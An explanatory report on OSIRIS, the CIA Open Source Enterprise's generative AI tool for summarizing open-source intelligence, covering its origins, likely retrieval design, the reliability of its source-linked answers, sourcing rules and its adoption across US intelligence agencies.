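# OSIRIS: the CIA's generative AI tool for open-source intelligence

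## What did the CIA announce in September 2023, and why did it want such a tool?

OSIRIS is a generative AI tool for American intelligence analysts. It summarizes newspapers, broadcasts, websites and other openly available material, and answers questions about their contents. It belongs to the Open Source Enterprise, the division of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that collects, translates and analyzes such material for all US intelligence agencies.

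In September 2023 the CIA described a generative AI tool for open-source intelligence to Bloomberg but did not name it. Peter Martin and Katrina Manson (2023), in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China*, reported on 26 September that the agencies would soon get their own equivalent of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released ten months earlier. Their report is based on an interview with Randy Nixon, then director of the Open Source Enterprise, and on information from unnamed agency officials. OSIRIS fits this description, and thousands of analysts were using it by May 2024.

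### What Nixon promised and what the CIA withheld

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Nixon wanted this technology to help analysts search the division's holdings. The tool would automatically summarize documents, group related ones and show analysts relevant material. Nixon described this as "the machines are pushing you the right information." Users would be able to see the original source of whatever they were reading, and to ask questions in conversation and get answers that Nixon said were "also sourced." Nixon called chat the "next level," which leaves it unclear whether the first version would include it, although the report's opening paragraphs describe the ChatGPT-like feature as coming soon.

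The tool would work on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is unrelated to open-source software. The *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines OSINT as intelligence drawn exclusively from "publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. Publicly available information is anything a person may lawfully see or hear, such as a newspaper, a broadcast or a social media post. Commercially available information is data for sale, including satellite images and mobile phone location records. In a 2023 podcast interview with Janes, a publisher of defense information, Nixon defined OSINT more loosely as whatever is out in the open and "collectible or purchasable." Martin and Manson note that the agencies class purchased phone-location data as open source even if it is for sale only to governments,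 which is one reason for the privacy concerns about the tool.

All 18 organizations of the US intelligence community would have access to the tool, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the intelligence agencies of the military branches. Policymakers and the public would not have access, so officials who rely on intelligence would see the tool's output only after an analyst had used it in a report.

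The CIA did not tell Bloomberg which language model the tool would use, or how it would keep information from leaking onto the open internet. Because the model is unnamed, "own" in Bloomberg's headline could mean either that the agency trained a model itself or that it added its own documents and interface to a model bought from a company. Bloomberg also reported no budget, no test results and no launch date beyond "soon."

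### From radio monitoring to the Open Source Enterprise

The division that made these promises is older than the CIA. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, a history in the CIA's own journal, traces it to Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state who feared that war would close American embassies and cut off their reporting. Long saw foreign radio as a partial substitute. On 26 February 1941 the Federal Communications Commission, the regulator of domestic radio, received money to start a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service. Its staff transcribed, translated and analyzed foreign broadcasts. In their first analytic report, dated 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, they warned that Japanese radio had grown more hostile and had stopped appealing for peace.

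The service passed to the War Department at the end of 1945 and to the Central Intelligence Group in August 1946, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service*. In 1947 it became part of the new CIA as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service.

It kept that name until 2005, when the government built the Open Source Center around it. The change followed criticism from the WMD Commission, which had examined what the agencies got wrong about Iraq's weapons. In the announcement, John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, called the Center "the centerpiece of my response" to the commission's demand for more attention to open information (ODNI, 2005). It now covered the internet, databases, video and commercial imagery as well as press and broadcasts. The Center was based at the CIA, whose director ran it on Negroponte's behalf, and it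 opened on 1 November (CIA, 2005).

On 1 October 2015 the Center became the Open Source Enterprise, within a new CIA branch called the Directorate of Digital Innovation. *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the division had for decades sold or released some of its translations to outside readers. The CIA ended that at the close of 2013, citing the cost and the amount of material already online. Nixon continued this ten-year-old policy when he kept the new tool from the public.

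This history also explains why one CIA division could offer software to 18 organizations. The CIA's director manages open-source work for the whole intelligence community and delegates its daily running to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. Nixon told Janes that the division already ran the shared technology the agencies use to store and deliver open-source material. The division could therefore distribute a new tool through existing channels.

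### More material than analysts could read

Nixon's main argument for the tool was the volume of information collected. He told Bloomberg it had grown so much over 80 years that it could be "at times unusable for our consumers." He told Janes this was "our greatest weakness today."

Officials and experts give only rough figures for how much data the world produces. Nixon had read that it was 12.8 quintillion bytes a day, or 12.8 million terabytes. Harding's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* puts it at more than 400 million terabytes, about thirty times as much. Neither number measures what an analyst might want to read, and Nixon dismissed most of the total as "garbage, cat videos." But the difficulty is easy to believe without these figures, because a wartime service of several hundred people could hope to follow the main foreign radio stations, while no staff of plausible size could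 read the world's social media.

In the Janes interview, Nixon described language models as a way to summarize huge collections so that readers could find what mattered. The day before the interview, his division had held its first class on how to question such models. He said the division could move sooner than others because much of its work runs on unclassified systems, where it can try out a company's product quickly, while classified networks require a long approval process.

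The agencies were also criticized for neglecting open sources. Favere (2024), who spent 15 years at the Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor, surveys this criticism in *Debating Open Source*. In 2019, Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor, and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, argued that leaving open-source collection at the CIA was like "keeping the air force within the army." They wanted a separate agency because they thought an organization devoted to secrets would always treat public information as second-class. In *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points to more ordinary causes. She says that Congress funded the work unevenly, managers told new analysts "don't chase CNN," and strict rules on handling Americans' data made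 the agencies wary of large public datasets, in which it is often impossible to tell whose information is whose.

Nixon rejected the premise, telling Janes that open sources had always mattered and that outsiders underrated the agencies' work because private firms can advertise their successes and the CIA cannot. He was defending his own division, and nobody outside can check secret successes. But his account does not really conflict with the complaint about technology, since analysts may have valued open sources all along and still lacked the means to get through them.

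Favere is more sceptical of the remedy. She argues that most of the prominent reformers never worked as open-source officers and that they skip the questions practitioners debate, such as how much sorting and checking the data needs before colleagues can use it. She grants that the technology is promising but calls AI-enabled open-source work a "shiny object" that deserves "healthy skepticism." A summarizing tool helps with the reading, but people still have to decide what the division should collect and who vouches for it.

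Competition with China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, may also have been a motive. Martin and Manson describe the tool as part of a wider government campaign to compete with China, and their headline focuses on that rivalry. But none of the remarks they quote from Nixon mentions China, and Nixon's stated reason was the amount of unread material. The rivalry certainly shaped the wider debate, since advocates of open-source intelligence often cite China's own investment in it, but the evidence that it drove this project is the reporters' framing.

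### A forerunner: Harding's OSCAR

Harding's *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR* proposed a similar system for the intelligence community in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. OSCAR, short for "open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting," would be a modest version of JARVIS, the computerized assistant of the comic-book hero Iron Man. It would sort through millions of images and pages of text for analysts.

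She had in mind an analyst with two or three hours to write an item for the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary for the White House, and far too much to read first. She told Janes in 2022 that one company's software could already condense two weeks of information into a 20-page paper, and that existing products could get the agencies about 80% of the way to OSCAR. Her paper cites estimates that such a system could save an analyst up to 364 hours a year, or seven hours a week, though the system did not exist. Amazon Web Services, which paid for the study, sells cloud computing, one of the three things OSCAR depends on.

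Harding thought the obstacles were mostly inside the agencies. Analysts under daily deadlines had no time to experiment with new tools. Security officers feared that searches on unclassified systems would show an adversary what the agencies cared about. Buying software was also slow, and getting a cloud provider through the government's approval process in 18 months counted as extremely fast. In a shorter version of her argument in The Cipher Brief, she urged that agencies should have to prove that anything they built themselves was better than what they could buy. The CIA has not named the model behind the tool it announced in 2023, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed that advice.

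OSCAR and Nixon's tool have much in common, especially automatic summaries of public material. Harding said friends in the intelligence community were already telling her they needed an OSCAR. But Martin and Manson do not mention her proposal, and the two may be similar only because people facing the same backlog had the same idea.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets picked up the Bloomberg report within days, and most had no other source for what the tool would do. Where their accounts differ from Bloomberg's, they have usually added something or made a mistake.

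SiliconANGLE's *The CIA says it's building a ChatGPT-style generative AI chatbot* (2023) appeared the same evening. It said investigators would be able to "scour the entire public web," which Nixon did not claim in Bloomberg's report. It also called him director of the CIA's "AI unit" and changed China's target date from 2030 to 2023. It reported that Nixon would not reveal how the chatbot was "being trained," though Bloomberg's report does not mention training. That detail matters because a chatbot can answer questions about a document it has never trained on if the software finds the document and supplies it with the question. SiliconANGLE added an outside opinion from the technology analyst Charles King, who praised the plan to show sources and thought commercial chatbots would be wise to copy it.

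The strangest addition is the claim in The Millennial Source's *The CIA has a new AI tool similar to ChatGPT* that the chat function lets "users share info with each other." But Nixon had spoken of chatting with machines. The mistake probably comes from another line in Bloomberg's report, which calls chat a logical part of distributing intelligence faster.

Some changes were a matter of emphasis. International Business Times' *CIA Is Developing A ChatGPT-Style AI Chatbot To Aid Data Analysts* predicted that the tool would "radically overhaul" how agencies process data. The Washington Examiner's *CIA experimenting with open-source chatbot for intelligence gathering* closely follows Bloomberg's text, but its headline describes a planned rollout as an experiment. The headline's "open-source chatbot" could also be mistaken for open-source software, a confusion the intelligence term tends to cause.

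The subheading of Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* credits the news to Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, but Nixon gave the interview. The article does quote Mulchandani from a cybersecurity conference about two weeks earlier, where he said that AI was excellent at finding patterns in large amounts of data but that "in areas where it requires precision, we're going to be incredibly challenged." He compared it to a "crazy drunk friend" whose wild suggestions can still be useful. Techopedia's *US CIA’s Chatbot Shows AI Copilots are the New Search Engines* took these remarks as a sign that the CIA had planned for the tool's weaknesses, but Mulchandani was talking about AI in general, and neither article quotes him on Nixon's project. Techopedia itself worried that an analyst might act on a hallucination, a false statement that a language model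 presents as fact, without checking it.

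## How does the tool work, and how far can its sourced answers be trusted?

The CIA did not name the tool that Nixon described in 2023, so we can identify it as OSIRIS only from later descriptions. The clearest is in the CIA's own journal, where Pulju (2024) explains in a footnote to *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* that OSIRIS belongs to the Open Source Enterprise and is available to the intelligence community. It "reached initial operational capability in 2023," so its first users could start using it that year. That timing fits Nixon's "soon," and the functions match too. According to a May 2024 Associated Press report in Newsday, OSIRIS writes annotated summaries of open-source material, has a chatbot for follow-up questions, and serves analysts across the 18 agencies.

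Mulchandani, the CIA's technology chief, came close to confirming the match that same month. In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, the Associated Press reporter Frank Bajak (2024) asked him whether OSIRIS was the agency's only large-scale use of a language model. Mulchandani replied, "That's the only one we have disclosed publicly." The CIA had disclosed Nixon's tool eight months earlier, so if OSIRIS were a different tool, the agency would have disclosed two. His answer therefore strongly suggests, though it doesn't prove, that they are the same tool.

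### From a foreign broadcast to an answer

Jennifer Ewbank's October 2024 essay, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, gives the fullest description of OSIRIS. Ewbank was the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early that year, in charge of the branch that contains the Open Source Enterprise. Her account is short, but remarks by Nixon and Mulchandani fill in some of the steps.

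Collection comes first and covers much more than social media. At a June 2024 roundtable that Pulju summarizes, Nixon said that the most useful public information is often still in print, on television or on the radio. OSIRIS also takes in data the agencies buy.

Much of this material is in foreign languages, and much of it is speech. Ewbank writes that AI sorts, translates and transcribes it so that analysts can get through it faster. Mulchandani told Bajak that the CIA does some of this processing with AI other than language models. Nixon told Janes in 2023 that machine translation worked "great on some languages" and only "okay" on others. His linguists review the software's first drafts because one wrong word can change the meaning of a whole text. He did not say what share they review, but the staff cannot check every translation because there is too much material to read.

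Specialists also shape the collection. Ewbank says the system builds on "decades of human expertise and curated data." Curation normally means people choose, sort and label the sources, though she does not explain how the division does it.

A large language model then summarizes the material. The Associated Press calls the summaries "annotated" without defining the word, but the notes presumably show which documents each summary draws on. That would fit Nixon's promise of visible sources for both the summaries and the chat.

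Analysts can question the material further through the chatbot, which Ewbank suggests using to understand the collection, test assumptions or explore alternative scenarios. No document can directly support a scenario the model has just made up, so even if OSIRIS works exactly as Nixon promised, source links can cover only part of what it writes.

The 2024 interviews also help clarify what "own" meant in Bloomberg's headline. Newsday reported that OSIRIS uses several commercial AI models, so the CIA evidently built an application around other companies' models rather than one it had trained itself. Mulchandani declined to name the suppliers. He told Bajak that the agency as a whole was evaluating and using "practically all" of the leading models, both commercial and open-source (in the software sense), because each new release overtook the last. Nobody has disclosed which model does which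 job in OSIRIS, or how often the CIA replaces them, so a 2024 test of the tool's accuracy might reveal little about it today.

### Finding the documents before writing the answer

Officials have not explained how OSIRIS finds the documents that answer a question. It probably uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them.

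In a typical system of this kind, the software cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a user types a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then sends the language model the question and these passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages and mark which one supports each sentence. The software turns these marks into the links that the user sees.

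This design would fit what officials have described. A language model learns from text up to a certain date, but the Open Source Enterprise collects new material constantly, and retraining a model on each day's news would be impractical. A model that answers from its training alone has no usable record of which documents it learned each fact from, so it could not reliably supply the links Nixon promised. Keeping the documents in a separate database would also let the CIA change models easily. The division already ran such a database, a shared system for storing the agencies' open-source material.

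Other designs are possible. The model could write its answer first, and the software could then look for documents that seem to match. The links would then lead to documents the model had never used. A daily summary might not need a search, because the software could give the model a fixed batch of articles.

Retrieval makes hallucination less likely but does not prevent it. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a probable next word, and a probable sentence can be false. Mulchandani told Bajak that these systems are "probabilistic in nature, so they are not precise." Even when the search returns the right passage, a model may drop the word "reportedly," confuse two officials with the same surname, or fill a gap with a plausible detail. If the search returns the wrong passages, the model may write a fluent answer based on them.

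### What a source link leaves open

A sentence with a link after it can look checked when it hasn't been. The reader still has to establish whether the linked document exists, supports the sentence, is reliable, and is independent of the other documents cited, and also what the answer left out.

Ensuring that a cited source exists is the easiest problem to solve. A chatbot without a search function can produce a made-up title and author, but a system that links only to its own database can reject any reference that doesn't match a stored document. The system also has to keep a copy of each source as the model used it, because web pages change and people delete posts, and an analyst may not follow the link until a month later.

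It is harder for software to guarantee that a source supports a sentence, because that depends on meaning. Suppose a newspaper reports that a ministry is considering buying drones, and the tool summarizes this as "the ministry is buying drones." The link works and the article is about the right ministry and drones, but the sentence is wrong. An analyst in a hurry could easily glance at the article and miss the difference.

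Small error rates also add up over a long summary. In a hypothetical example, with numbers not drawn from OSIRIS, a summary has ten cited sentences, each with a 95% chance of being supported by its source. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about four in ten such summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence.

The result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If they always came together, perhaps because the search had fetched the wrong document, 95% of summaries would be clean and 5% would be wrong throughout. If no two errors ever fell in the same summary, only half of the summaries would be clean. The average in every case is one unsupported sentence for every two summaries. An analyst deciding how much to check a tool's output would therefore need to know how its errors are distributed as well as how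 many there are.

Researchers have found much higher error rates in commercial assistants. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. An automated checker compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources, and doctors assessed its judgments. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. The errors seem to have clustered in some answers, because if they had occurred independently at that rate, only about 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported.

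The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on news, which is closer to what OSIRIS handles. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%.

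Neither study tested OSIRIS, and their figures may well understate its reliability. OSIRIS draws on a collection that specialists helped assemble, while the assistants in the studies relied on the open web, and language models have improved considerably since these tests. However, a machine-translated regional broadcast is harder to summarize than a health page in English. The CIA has not published a comparable figure, so the studies mainly show that a citation is weak evidence that a sentence is right.

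Even an accurate summary is false if the article it summarizes is false. Participants in Pulju's roundtable said open sources are difficult to validate because analysts must spot false information, some of it deliberate, and judge whether a source is credible and in a position to know. Sam Gordy, who heads the American arm of Janes, described how much work this takes. His company rates the access and credibility of some 700 people who supply it with information, and keeps a record of how reliable each has been. A link to the source lets an analyst begin that kind of assessment. At the same event, Harding wanted the agencies to make more use of tools like OSIRIS, including to identify bias in sources, though analysts would need to check any bias the tools identified.

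Several links may also lead back to one source. If ten newspapers reprint a ministry's statement, an answer that cites all ten looks well confirmed, although only the ministry has made the claim. Nixon promised that users could see the original source, but he may have meant either the newspaper article the model used or the statement the newspaper relied on.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the links in an answer only support what it includes. Relevant material may never have entered the collection. Nixon and his counterpart at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the roundtable that they could not afford all the commercial data their colleagues wanted. The search may also rank a crucial passage too low, or the model may cut it to keep the summary short. Mulchandani warned Bajak of a "rabbit hole" problem, in which models become biased and too narrowly focused. An analyst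 could check every link and still miss these problems. Finding them takes a separate search or enough knowledge of the subject to notice what is missing.

### Leaving the checking to analysts

Officials reply that analysts, not the software, are responsible for getting things right. Mulchandani told Bajak that analysts must be able to explain "with full certainty" the data they cite and how they reached their conclusions. He added, "Our tradecraft has not changed," referring to the profession's working methods and standards. In Newsday, Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted that any president would ever accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation.

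Mulchandani repeated his "crazy, drunk friend" comparison to Bajak and added that he would not yet use generative AI to design an airplane, where "close enough" is no good. His caution is sensible, but the comparison suits the brainstorming that Ewbank describes much better than it suits summarization, which Mulchandani named in the same interview as the CIA's main use for language models. People read a summary to learn what the documents contain, and an imaginative mistake doesn't help them do that.

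The formal rule is Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which ODNI issued in 2015. It requires a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote must identify the source well enough for a reader to find it. If the source's relevance would not be clear to someone who looked it up, the analyst must explain it. When a source may change or disappear, such as an internet post, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year.

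The directive also addresses reliability and independence, which a link alone does not. Analysts should cite the most original source that is suitable for analysis. They must also describe factors that affect a source's quality, such as possible bias or deception, when they matter to a judgment. The directive "strongly" encourages analysts to add a statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully confirm or contradict each other. A companion directive on analytic standards, ODNI's *ICD 203*, addresses omissions by requiring analytic offices to identify critical gaps in their information. Following all of these rules would answer the five questions about as well as anyone can.

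But Directive 206 applies only to certain finished products, which an agency's analysts write and the agency reviews and distributes to outside readers. Ewbank says OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" and only helps specialists make sense of the material. By her description, the directive doesn't apply to an answer on an analyst's screen until the analyst puts the information into a report.

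This is a reasonable division of labor, much like letting a journalist read anything but requiring evidence for what goes into print. But it catches only the errors that reach a report. If a faulty summary leads an analyst to conclude that nothing important has happened, the analyst may not write a report, which leaves reviewers no endnotes to check. The directive also lets the agency issue urgent reports without full sourcing if it adds the sourcing and reissues them within 30 days.

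Readers of a finished report may also see fewer sources than its author did. One participant in Pulju's roundtable said the templates for the President's Daily Brief and other products encourage analysts to list only a few sources. The templates also favor reports formally issued by an agency, which many open-source items are not. An analyst might check twenty links in OSIRIS and cite only two or three in the report.

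Mulchandani's claim that tradecraft had not changed also needs some qualification. Two months earlier, the national open-source strategy had called for changes to training and tradecraft because of generative AI's "inaccuracies and hallucinations," as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The two positions are compatible if he meant that analysts still had to justify their conclusions, while their methods of checking had to develop.

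In December 2024 ODNI issued a more detailed standard, 206-01, for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it covers material from generative AI and tells agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to these rules, analysts must now cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. A tool's answer can depend on the version of the model, the wording of the question and the instructions built into the system. OSIRIS uses several models, so an analyst would need to know which one wrote a given answer. The standard also requires analysts who get data from a reseller to record who created it and any changes made since, which should help to show when ten articles share a single origin.

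Pangea Research adds that the standard requires a full assessment to describe how good its sources are, but requires a daily media digest only to identify them. An OSIRIS summary looks more like a digest. If the agencies treat it as one, it could meet the standard by naming its sources and leave readers to decide which to believe.

Sixteen months later the CIA was still working on these questions. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no human was involved in writing it. Ellis's quoted remarks do not connect the report to OSIRIS, so Ewbank's statement about that tool may still hold. But if Semafor is right, the CIA no longer always has an analyst between the model and the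 finished text, and its official answer on accuracy relies on that analyst. Ellis said people would stay involved in the work of the agency's planned AI "coworkers," which would compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The Cipher Brief reported that he also said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output.

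## Who has used the tool, and what is known of its results?

By May 2024, about eight months after its probable launch, thousands of analysts were using OSIRIS. Officials have praised it, but no one appears to have published an error rate, an evaluation or an estimate of the time it saves.

### From first users to thousands

Pulju stated that OSIRIS reached initial operational capability in 2023. The statement doesn't include the number of users, and agencies can use the term "initial operational capability" for a basic version that still lacks some planned features.

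OSIRIS probably launched around the end of September 2023. In *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, published in the same issue of the CIA's journal, Richard (2024) writes that the Open Source Enterprise launched a platform at the end of fiscal year 2023, which closed on 30 September. The platform uses generative AI to pick out and summarize world events from the division's collection. Daniel Richard was then a senior official in the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which housed the division. He does not name the platform, but its owner, date and function all fit OSIRIS. If it is the same tool, the launch that Nixon said would come "soon" may have been only days away when Bloomberg published its interview with Nixon on 26 September. Richard mentions no chatbot, so the first version may have offered only summaries.

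The only public figure for how many people use OSIRIS seems to come from the Associated Press. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported on 23 May that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies "now use" OSIRIS. He does not give a source for the number or explain what counts as use, so it could include people who tried the chatbot once as well as people who read its summaries every morning. He also does not break the number down by agency, so most of the users could have worked at the CIA.

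Even so, thousands of users in eight months is a lot for a government system, and it suggests that OSIRIS had moved past the trial stage. It is weaker evidence that analysts preferred OSIRIS to the alternatives, because it may have been the only chatbot some of them could use at work. Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

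Mulchandani, who oversaw the project, told Bajak that OSIRIS had been "an absolute home run for us" and called summarization a "game-changer" for following public sentiment and global trends. He offered no measurements. He also said the CIA had beaten "by a big margin" a timetable from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group that had given the agencies two years to get beyond pilot projects. The user figure supports that claim, but the timetable concerned how quickly the agencies adopted the technology, not how accurate it was.

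Richard also writes that "commercial AI thought leaders" called the division's work one of the best uses of large language models, but he doesn't name them or say what they saw. He credits the division with early warnings of coups, unrest and disasters. Its staff were issuing such warnings long before they had a language model, and he doesn't say how much the new platform contributed.

The closest thing to an official claim about accuracy came in March 2025 from Kevin Carlson, the division's executive director. According to INSA's *Coffee & Conversation with Kevin Carlson* (2025), a summary from an association of intelligence professionals and contractors, Carlson said automation had greatly improved the "speed and accuracy" of open-source intelligence delivery. The summary gives no figures and does not name OSIRIS. Automation could also refer to translation or collection, and accurate delivery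 might only mean that reports reach the right people.

Officials have disclosed more about the results of other projects. Bajak describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to investigate Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Compared with human analysts working alone, it found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade. These were leads, and some may have been wrong, but the figures compare the software with people doing the same job. The CIA may have run a similar comparison for OSIRIS without publishing the results.

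### A strategy for a tool already in use

ODNI and the CIA released the national open-source strategy in March 2024, when OSIRIS was already running. The strategy shows what the agencies wanted from this kind of technology, but it came too late to be the reason the CIA built the tool.

Its goal is to make open-source intelligence the "INT of first resort" ("INT" is the profession's shorthand for a type of intelligence). Analysts would try public and commercial sources before asking for an intercepted call or a report from a spy. Pulju summarizes four priorities: coordinating data purchases and sharing, managing collection jointly, adopting new tools faster, and training people to common standards.

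OSIRIS fits most obviously under new tools, but it depends on the other three. It can summarize a commercial dataset only if an agency has bought the data and is allowed to share it, and its answers are only as useful as its users' ability to judge them. The strategy calls for open-source officers to be "at the forefront" of testing generative AI, as quoted in The Washington Times, and for the methods they develop to set the standard for how people and machines work together. In effect, OSIRIS users were testing the technology for colleagues who handle secrets.

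The *IC OSINT Strategy* also commits its leaders to measuring outcomes, and to reviewing the strategy and drawing up action plans every year. The strategy runs only to the end of 2026. Its leaders do not seem to have published any measurements of what OSIRIS achieved in that time.

### Who should run open-source intelligence?

Three months after the strategy came out, about two dozen practitioners and outside experts met to debate whether the agencies were organized properly for this work. The organizers asked four speakers to "push the bounds" in arguing for different arrangements, so what they argued may be more extreme than what they believe.

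Harding, who had proposed a similar tool in 2022, defended the existing system, in which each agency keeps its own open-source staff and the Open Source Enterprise coordinates them. She argued that a new agency would be disruptive to set up and no more likely to get enough money. But she wanted more resources for the Enterprise and suggested that its chief report directly to the CIA's director. She also proposed expanding tools like OSIRIS for summarizing, translating and distributing material, and for finding new insights in it.

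Kristin Wood, a former deputy director of innovation and technology at the Open Source Center, proposed a nonprofit consortium of public and private organizations. It would look for useful data and software in what she described as a $58 billion industry, check the sources and negotiate prices. She thought $20 million might be enough to run it at first. Gordy, of Janes, wanted companies to do nearly all open-source collection and analysis so that the agencies could concentrate on secrets. Janes sells open-source intelligence, so it could expect to benefit.

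The most expensive option was a separate agency with 2,000 to 3,000 people and a budget above $1 billion. William Usher, who had spent 32 years at the CIA, argued for it at the meeting and in an accompanying article, *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency*. He complains in the article that agencies often pay several times for the same data because nobody requires them to share it. His new agency would control purchases across the intelligence community and be an "ideal sandbox" for experiments with language models.

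If a separate agency were created, it would presumably take over OSIRIS. Pulju expects that under Wood's or Gordy's plan, the agencies would collect and process much less digital material themselves. OSIRIS would then have less to summarize unless companies supplied the documents behind their reports.

One division built OSIRIS and made it available to 18 agencies without an act of Congress or a new headquarters, which supports Harding's argument. But sharing software is easier than sharing data, because an agency can use another's tool without giving up control of its own budget. OSIRIS therefore doesn't resolve Usher's complaint about duplicate purchases.

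Nixon's main concern was money. He told the meeting that the gap between what the agencies did with open sources and what they could do was growing because funding had not kept up with the supply of commercial data. He said open-source budgets had been falling, though he acknowledged that some spending might be recorded under other names. He had sounded less worried in his 2023 interview with Janes, saying that "we're okay" if one counted all the agencies' resources together. The growing market for commercial data could explain the change, since a fixed budget buys a shrinking share of what is for sale.

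Nixon and Brad Ahlskog, his counterpart at the DIA, also doubted that central purchasing would save much, because earlier attempts had done little to lower prices. This weakens the financial case for both the consortium and the new agency. Everyone at the meeting wanted more money for open sources but agreed that the overall intelligence budget was unlikely to grow. The money would therefore have to come from other kinds of intelligence, but apart from a joke about skipping a satellite, no one suggested what to cut.

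Some participants thought attitudes were as much of a problem as budgets. One said that most analysts prefer secret reports and lack the language skills to use open sources fully. Mulchandani had told Bajak a month earlier that the CIA had little cultural resistance to AI. Both could be right, since an analyst may enjoy using a chatbot and still trust an intercepted phone call more than a newspaper. OSIRIS can help with the language problem by offering translated summaries, but it will not by itself change which sources analysts trust.

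Favere's article appeared with the account of the meeting. She finds AI both promising and overhyped, and says few people really understand it. She does not mention OSIRIS. She is more interested in whether open-source officers should mainly be data analysts or experts in foreign media, languages and cultures, a question that software cannot settle. She thinks it was a healthy sign that senior leaders did not choose a solution, because nobody had yet shown clearly what the problem was or how to fix it. Yet she ends by urging them to act forcefully and warns that half measures won't be enough. These positions are hard to reconcile, unless she means that leaders should first decide what the job is and then fund it properly.

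National Security Institute's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025) argued again for a new agency the following January. The DIA made a smaller change, merging its open-source center with a unit that studies documents and other collected media. A DIA official said the merger was allowing more in-depth analysis, according to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026).

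### OSIRIS and the CIA's newer systems

Officials have said very little about OSIRIS by name since Ewbank described it in October 2024. The only public mention from 2025 or 2026 appears to be in GovCon Wire, a news site for government contractors, which repeated her description in an article about another former CIA official. Carlson discussed AI and open-source intelligence at least twice in 2025, at the INSA event and in FedScoop's *How the CIA is using AI for its open source intelligence mission*, but the published summaries of both conversations don't mention OSIRIS. The CIA may have renamed the tool or built it into something else. It has not announced shutting it down, and OSIRIS may still be in use but attract little attention because it is no longer new.

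The CIA has talked more about its other AI systems, whose achievements are easily mistaken for those of OSIRIS. In January 2025, The New York Times reported that the agency had built a chatbot that lets analysts talk to simulated foreign leaders. This task differs from summarizing documents because the chatbot is supposed to give answers that the real leaders never gave, so success at one task would be little evidence of success at the other.

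The agency was also building systems to support many AI tools at once. The office of Lakshmi Raman, a senior CIA official responsible for AI, had created a central platform for deploying models and a searchable catalog of tools and datasets, according to a May report on a talk she gave (Vanderbilt University, 2025).

Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, later said the agency had hundreds of AI projects under way. According to MeriTalk, he said the CIA had trained thousands of officers in the basics of AI, deployed a chatbot and made agreements with four major cloud companies. It could sometimes give users a new commercial model within seven to ten days of its release. Soong didn't name the chatbot, but it appears in a list of tools for the CIA's own staff, which suggests that it is separate from OSIRIS, which serves all the agencies. He also said the CIA was building retrieval-augmented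 generation into analysts' daily work. This makes it a little more likely that OSIRIS uses the method too, though Soong was speaking about the agency in general.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the best-known figures in a speech on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, says the CIA "tested" 300 projects, in areas including data processing and translation. If so, some of them may never have reached ordinary users. The total also doesn't show how many of the projects work well.

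OSIRIS had been generating summaries since 2023, so the AI-generated report that Ellis announced as a first in the same speech was presumably new only in being a formal intelligence report. Ellis did not say how long it took, what it was about or whether its readers found it useful. He expected AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, and Semafor reported that the CIA planned to have them in all its analysis platforms within two years. Ellis also said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

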